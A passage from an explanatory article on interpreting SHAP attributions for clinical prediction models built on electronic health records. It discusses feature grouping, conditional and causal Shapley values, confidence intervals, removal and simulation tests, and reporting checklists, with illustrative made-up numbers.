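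Treating creatinine and filtration rate as a single player has a practical advantage, although neither 8 nor 6 is correct in general. Marginal SHAP normally pairs one patient's creatinine with another patient's filtration rate. With a single player, the software takes both values from the same person, which removes most of these impossible combinations. Adding up ordinary SHAP values afterwards doesn't remove them, because the software has already run the model on the impossible records. Some contradictions remain even with a single player, since the laboratory also uses age and sex to calculate the filtration rate. Grouping also makes the computation much faster, because ten groups have only 1,024 subsets, however many features they contain.

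Most published feature groups follow organs or data types, but features can also be grouped by whether they reflect the patient's physiology or the process of care. Brosula, Corbin and Chen (2024), in *Pathophysiological Features in Electronic Medical Records Sustain Model Performance*, grouped features by source, such as medication orders, diagnosis codes and laboratory results, and then by this distinction. They attributed the model's performance, rather than its predictions, to these groups, both when the model was new and later on.

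Made-up AUROCs show how this works:

| Features available | AUROC at first | AUROC three years later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Physiology only | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Care process only | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.80 |

At first, the physiology features have an attribution of ½ (0.80 − 0.50) + ½ (0.84 − 0.78) = 0.18, and the care-process features have 0.16. Three years later, physiology has 0.195 and care process has 0.105, so the care-process features, which record what staff did, account for the model's whole decline.

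Brosula and colleagues examined three clinical prediction tasks. The features that contributed most to initial performance varied by task, but physiological features helped limit the loss of discrimination over time. This fits the earlier evidence that signals from ordering habits hold only where, and presumably when, staff order tests in the same way. However, the method doesn't explain any single patient's prediction, and the two categories overlap. For example, a lactate result describes the patient's blood but is available only if someone ordered the test.

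### Better estimates of conditional SHAP

Grouping features does not remove correlation between groups. Conditional SHAP accounts for this correlation, but analysts have to estimate the averages it requires, and three common ways of estimating them produce different errors.

The Gaussian approach assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. If S is the set of known features and U the unknown ones, the expected values of the unknown features are

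E[x_U | x_S] = μ_U + Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where μ holds the averages and Σ the variances and covariances. With two standardised tests, this reduces to r times the known value. The software draws values from the resulting distribution and averages the model's predictions.

Medical data often break the Gaussian assumption. In the functional deficit study, C-reactive protein ranged from 0 to 207 mg/L with a median of 2.5, so its distribution was heavily skewed. Taking logarithms helps with skew, but not with curved relationships. If a severity score is high at both low and high temperatures, its correlation with temperature can be zero. The Gaussian method then treats the two as independent and gives the marginal values. The method also fails when one known feature can be calculated exactly from others. Pulse pressure is systolic minus diastolic pressure, so if all three are known, Σ_SS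 has no inverse and the formula can't be computed without some adjustment.

A generative approach trains a model to produce plausible values for the unknown features given the known ones. It can learn skewed distributions and curved relationships, but it needs many examples and is likely to be least accurate for unusual patients, whose predictions doctors may most want explained. Drawing values at random also adds error. If the predictions for one set of known features have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 2 points.

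A surrogate approach avoids estimating values for the hidden features. It hides random features from the training records and trains a second model to predict the first model's output from the remaining ones. A perfect surrogate would return exactly the conditional average, but a real one smooths over some details, and the final SHAP values would not reveal this. In the tree that used creatinine and urea, the correct v(urea) was 0.398. If a surrogate estimated it as 0.300, creatinine's credit would rise from 0.187 to 0.236 and urea's would fall from 0.146 to 0.097. The two would still add up to 0.333, so the usual check that SHAP values sum to the prediction would pass.

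Analysts can compare estimators by hiding features in held-out records and measuring each estimator's squared error in predicting the original model's output. Part of this error is unavoidable because the hidden values are unknown, but that part is the same for every estimator. The estimator with the lowest error is the closest on average to the true conditional values, although this comparison doesn't measure how close. Even attributions computed from perfect conditional values would still give credit to medical tests the model never uses.

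### Shapley values with a causal graph

Some SHAP variants try to divide credit according to what causes what, which requires a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. According to Chen and colleagues, marginal SHAP is equivalent to assuming a graph with no arrows among the features.

Asymmetric Shapley values use the conditional value function but average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Causal Shapley values average over all orders, but their value function is the model's average prediction if someone set the known features to the patient's values and the features they affect changed in response.

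The table shows both applied to a linear model that uses only the first of two tests, with a coefficient of 1. The tests have a correlation of 0.9, and the patient has a value of 2 on both.

| Causal graph | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| First test affects second | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Second test affects first | 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 1.1 and 0.9 | 2 and 0 |

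The unused second test's attribution ranges from 0 to 1.8, depending on the graph and the method, so a wrong graph can distort attributions as much as ignoring causes.

Health records seldom supply the causal graph. Timestamps show which entry came first, but not whether it caused the later one. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and for each pair the researcher has to decide whether to draw an arrow, in which direction, and whether a hidden cause affects both features. How ill the patient is affects nearly everything in the record, and no column measures it fully. Treatment also creates loops, as when low blood pressure leads clinicians to give a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure. A standard causal graph allows no loops, so if the table has only one blood pressure value and one vasopressor entry per day, the graph cannot represent this process. The researcher would need separate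 features for each time point.

Even with a correct causal graph, an attribution is not a treatment effect. In the made-up hospital where a drug lowered severely ill patients' risk from 50% to 40%, the correct graph has an arrow from severity to the drug. For a treated, severely ill patient, the drug's causal Shapley value is then −2.2 percentage points, which is further from the true effect of −10 than the marginal value of −5.2. Setting a patient's severity to "severe" already implies an 80% chance of getting the drug, so the method credits most of the drug's benefit to severity. Someone who wants to know the drug's effect should estimate it directly, with a trial or a study designed for that purpose.

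### A model that is easier to explain

If many models predict equally well, researchers can choose the one whose attributions are most stable. The functional deficit study did this with a logistic regression that predicted slow walking, weak grip or poor balance from 20 body measurements and blood tests. It used a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients by penalizing the sum of their squares. The cross-validated error hardly changed over several orders of magnitude of penalty strength, so the researchers explained the model with the strongest penalty whose error was within one standard error of the minimum. This model's AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.751 for the prediction model.

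In the three-model example, the squared coefficients add up to 1 for the first model, 0.5 for the second and 5 for the third. All three predict almost equally well, so a ridge penalty favours the second, which splits the weight evenly. The penalty also makes large offsetting coefficients, such as 2 and −1, unlikely.

An even split is more stable, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. In that example, the outcome depended only on the first test. The even split is a convention for when the data can't show how to divide the credit. The penalty also left some rankings uncertain in the functional deficit study, where eight of the 20 features still had rank intervals that spanned ten or more positions. The chart describes only the penalised model, so a hospital can't use it to audit a different one. It would be simpler to deploy the penalised model and accept the loss of 0.002.

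Researchers can also use a model that people can read without SHAP, such as the additive model that exposed the asthma pattern in pneumonia patients. SHAP can help build one. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used records of 220,341 people aged 50 or older in Lothian, Scotland, 3.85% of whom had a fall or related injury within a year. They trained a random survival forest, which models the time until an event, and explained it with SHAP. They then built a Cox regression, a standard survival model in which, in its basic form, each feature multiplies the rate of an event by a fixed factor. They used the SHAP attributions to decide which features to drop, which needed curves instead of straight lines, and which to combine.

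Based on the SHAP results, the researchers dropped 15 of 59 features, added nonlinear terms for age, frailty, body mass index and local deprivation, and let the effect of age vary with stroke, osteoporosis, loop diuretics and frailty. The C-index measures how often a survival model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients has the event first.

| Cox model | C-index | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
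| 59 features, original | 0.715 | 73 |
| 59 features, with SHAP's suggestions | 0.719 | 70 |
| 409 features, original | 0.713 | 423 |
| 409 features, with SHAP's suggestions | 0.722 | 129 |

The first gain, 0.004 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007), is too small to matter much to a patient. The result with 409 features is more useful, because the model became much smaller and its predicted risks matched the observed risks better.

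This is a fairly safe way to use SHAP. A misleading attribution might produce a worse Cox model, but the researchers would see that when they tested it on new patients. The list of dropped features needs more caution. Eight of the 15 were classes of medication, and a drug can have a low attribution because few people take it or because a diagnosis provides the same information. Its absence from the model doesn't show that it has no effect on falls. The Cox model's coefficients are easy to read, but confounding affects them just as it affects SHAP values.

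### Intervals for SHAP values

In *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, Yang and Liu (2026) recommend reporting confidence intervals for individual patients' SHAP values. They suggest estimating these with the bootstrap, which involves drawing new training sets from the original patients with replacement, retraining the model on each and recalculating the attributions.

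The functional deficit study refitted its model 1,000 times and published a 95% interval for each feature's rank:

| Feature | Rank | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Sex | 2 | 2 to 7 |
| Height | 3 | 2 to 6 |
| C-reactive protein | 6 | 2 to 9 |
| Body mass index | 12 | 8 to 20 |

These intervals support the claim that age ranked first, but not that sex mattered more than height. The study also reports that the rankings from its 50 cross-validation models agreed closely, with a score of 0.95 out of 1. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two training sets in the same round of ten-fold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their patients, and the overall score can be high even when the features in the middle change places.

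Some confidence intervals for SHAP values ignore how much the values would change if the model were retrained. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100 patients and gets coefficients of 2 and −1 for the two nearly identical tests. It then computes SHAP values for 10,000 other patients. The second test's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.006. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.81, even though that test's true coefficient is zero.

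That interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of patients to average over. The model stays fixed, so averaging over more patients narrows the interval around 0.80 without moving it towards zero. If the hospital trained the model again on a new set of 100 patients, the second test's coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.5. In about 95% of such models, the coefficient would fall between −1 and 1, and mean absolute SHAP between 0 and 0.80.

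Averaging over retrained models doesn't fully solve this. A test with no effect would still have an average mean absolute SHAP of about 0.32, because absolute values are never negative and so errors can't cancel. Reporting how often the effect changes direction also helps. For this test, the effect would be positive in half the models and negative in the other half.

Attributions to groups of features tend to be more stable than attributions to single features. When Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues repeated their analysis on five different splits of the data, only six of the ten leading variables stayed in the top ten every time. But the three leading groups, social isolation, neighbourhood and socio-economic position, each ranked above health behaviours in all five splits. The order still depended on the population. Among people aged 15 to 44, health behaviours had the largest share of attribution.

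Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP. The intervals are for the true relationship between features and outcome instead of a fitted model. They estimate the marginal SHAP that a researcher would get from a model that gives the exact expected outcome for every combination of features.

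Averaging a trained model's SHAP values gives a biased estimate because the model's own errors affect the average, and flexible models don't improve fast enough with more data for the bias to become negligible. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the main part of the bias. For mean absolute SHAP, they also replace the absolute value's sharp corner at zero, where the usual theory doesn't apply, with a smooth curve. They make this curve sharper at a carefully chosen rate.

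The theory assumes that any combination of features that marginal SHAP creates by mixing two patients' values could also occur in a real patient. Health records often violate this assumption. For example, no patient has a last creatinine above the day's highest, so such a patient has no true risk to estimate. The method suits features that vary more freely, such as age and blood pressure. It also describes the information in the features, so a hospital that wants to know whether its own model relies on urea still has to examine that model.

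### Tests that change the model or the data

Researchers can check an attribution by removing the feature and seeing what happens. The functional deficit study trained models with age and sex alone, then added other groups of features:

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.734 |
| Age, sex and blood pressure | 0.732 |
| Age, sex and blood tests | 0.741 |
| Age, sex and body measurements | 0.750 |
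| All 20 features | 0.751 |

In the SHAP analysis, blood pressure accounted for about 10% of the grouped attribution and blood tests for about 15%. But adding blood pressure to age and sex didn't improve the AUROC, and the gain from adding blood tests could easily be due to chance. SHAP measures how much a feature changes the predictions, whether or not those changes make them more accurate. A reader who saw only the SHAP chart might have concluded that a screening programme needed blood samples.

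Removing a feature can understate its importance, because other features can supply the same information. Body measurements alone scored 0.701, but adding them to age and sex raised the score by only 0.016. Researchers should therefore remove correlated features together and also test each group by itself. Removal followed by retraining also doesn't test the original model. To test the original model, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues shuffled all the variables in a group together. The share of variance explained fell from 0.117 by 0.043 when they shuffled socio-economic position and by 0.011 when they shuffled health behaviours. Shuffling a group together keeps its variables consistent with one another but still breaks their links to everything else.

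They also changed the outcome. Lack of companionship ranked third among the predictors of chronic conditions, but those conditions included mental health disorders, which overlap with loneliness. When they left mental health disorders out of the count, the mean absolute SHAP value for lack of companionship fell from 0.093 to 0.041. Sepsis researchers could similarly use a definition of sepsis that doesn't depend on antibiotic orders.

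To see how much a model relies on clinicians' decisions, researchers can compare three models: one with physiological values, one with orders, drugs and test timing, and one with both. The first model may still detect who was tested after the "measured" flags are deleted. In the made-up hospital that measured lactate in 300 of 1,000 patients, the fill value of 1.85 identified the untested patients without any flag. Researchers therefore also need to check whether a model can predict from the remaining columns who had the test, which would mean the signal is still there.

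The most direct method is to test SHAP on a simulated outcome that depends only on features the researchers have chosen. They keep the real feature table, with its correlations and missing values, and replace only the outcome. They then train and explain a model with the same software and check whether the SHAP chart identifies the chosen features.

Suppose the researcher does this in the lactate example and makes the simulated risk depend only on whether staff ordered the test, with a risk of 2% without it and 18.7% with it. Lactate's SHAP values are −5.0 points for untested patients and +11.7 for tested ones, so its mean absolute SHAP is 7.0 points. This is the same as in the original example, where the lactate level mattered a great deal. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP would look the same in both cases, so the researcher would know not to use it to show that lactate levels matter.

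Failing a simulation test is more informative than passing one, because a simulation can only reveal problems that someone thought to include, and simulated outcomes are simpler than real ones.

### Explanation cards and checklists

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever supplies an explanation should also state which conclusions it supports. In its example, a model predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. A plot shows SHAP values rising with age. A doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar SHAP values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age in general.

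All three conclusions can be wrong. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age among the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, but the patient's predicted risk falls when the researchers increase only the patient's age. This can happen because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the age plot doesn't show those changes.

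Their card shows the SHAP values for the 50 most similar patients. The software also varies each of these patients' ages and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to how the model responds to age in patients like this one, but only if the lines are close together.

Günther and colleagues also prove that if each SHAP value depends little on the other features, the model is approximately a sum of separate effects in that region. The guarantee is loose, because with 20 features whose SHAP values each have a leftover standard deviation of 1 percentage point, it allows a typical error of up to 20 points. The dotted lines are more useful because they show the model's actual responses.

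With health records, varying creatinine while the filtration rate stays the same tests the model on impossible patients, so the lines on the card could be far apart for reasons that would never affect a real prediction. The card also covers only what the model computes. Günther and colleagues specify that the doctor they describe wants to know whether to trust the prediction, not how age affects the heart.

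They suggest that such cards could help companies comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to give users the information they need to interpret the output. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Checklists are meant for researchers rather than users. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any paper that reports attributions. It is based on five choices that can define an attribution: the value function, the reference the input is compared with, the path between the two, the way inputs are altered, and the rule for passing credit through a network. The first two matter most for most uses of SHAP, and DeepSHAP also needs the last. Yang and Liu also ask researchers to report how they prepared the data, how they constructed the features, and which settings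 they used for the explanation method.

For a clinical paper that uses SHAP on health records, a reasonable minimum would be:

- **Model:** which model the chart explains, whether it is the one the hospital would use, and whether the output is a probability or log-odds.
- **SHAP version:** marginal, conditional or path-dependent, with the software version and the number and type of background patients.
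- **Features:** time zero, the window, how each feature was calculated, how gaps were filled, and which features record orders, drugs or test timing.
- **Correlation:** which leading features are correlated, how they were grouped, and whether signed or absolute values were added first.
- **Stability:** intervals for the ranks from retrained models, not only from repeated SHAP calculations on one model.
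- **A direct test:** the performance without the leading group of features, and before the first relevant order or treatment.
- **Claim:** whether each statement about a feature concerns the model's calculation, the information in the record or the cause of the outcome, with separate evidence for anything causal.
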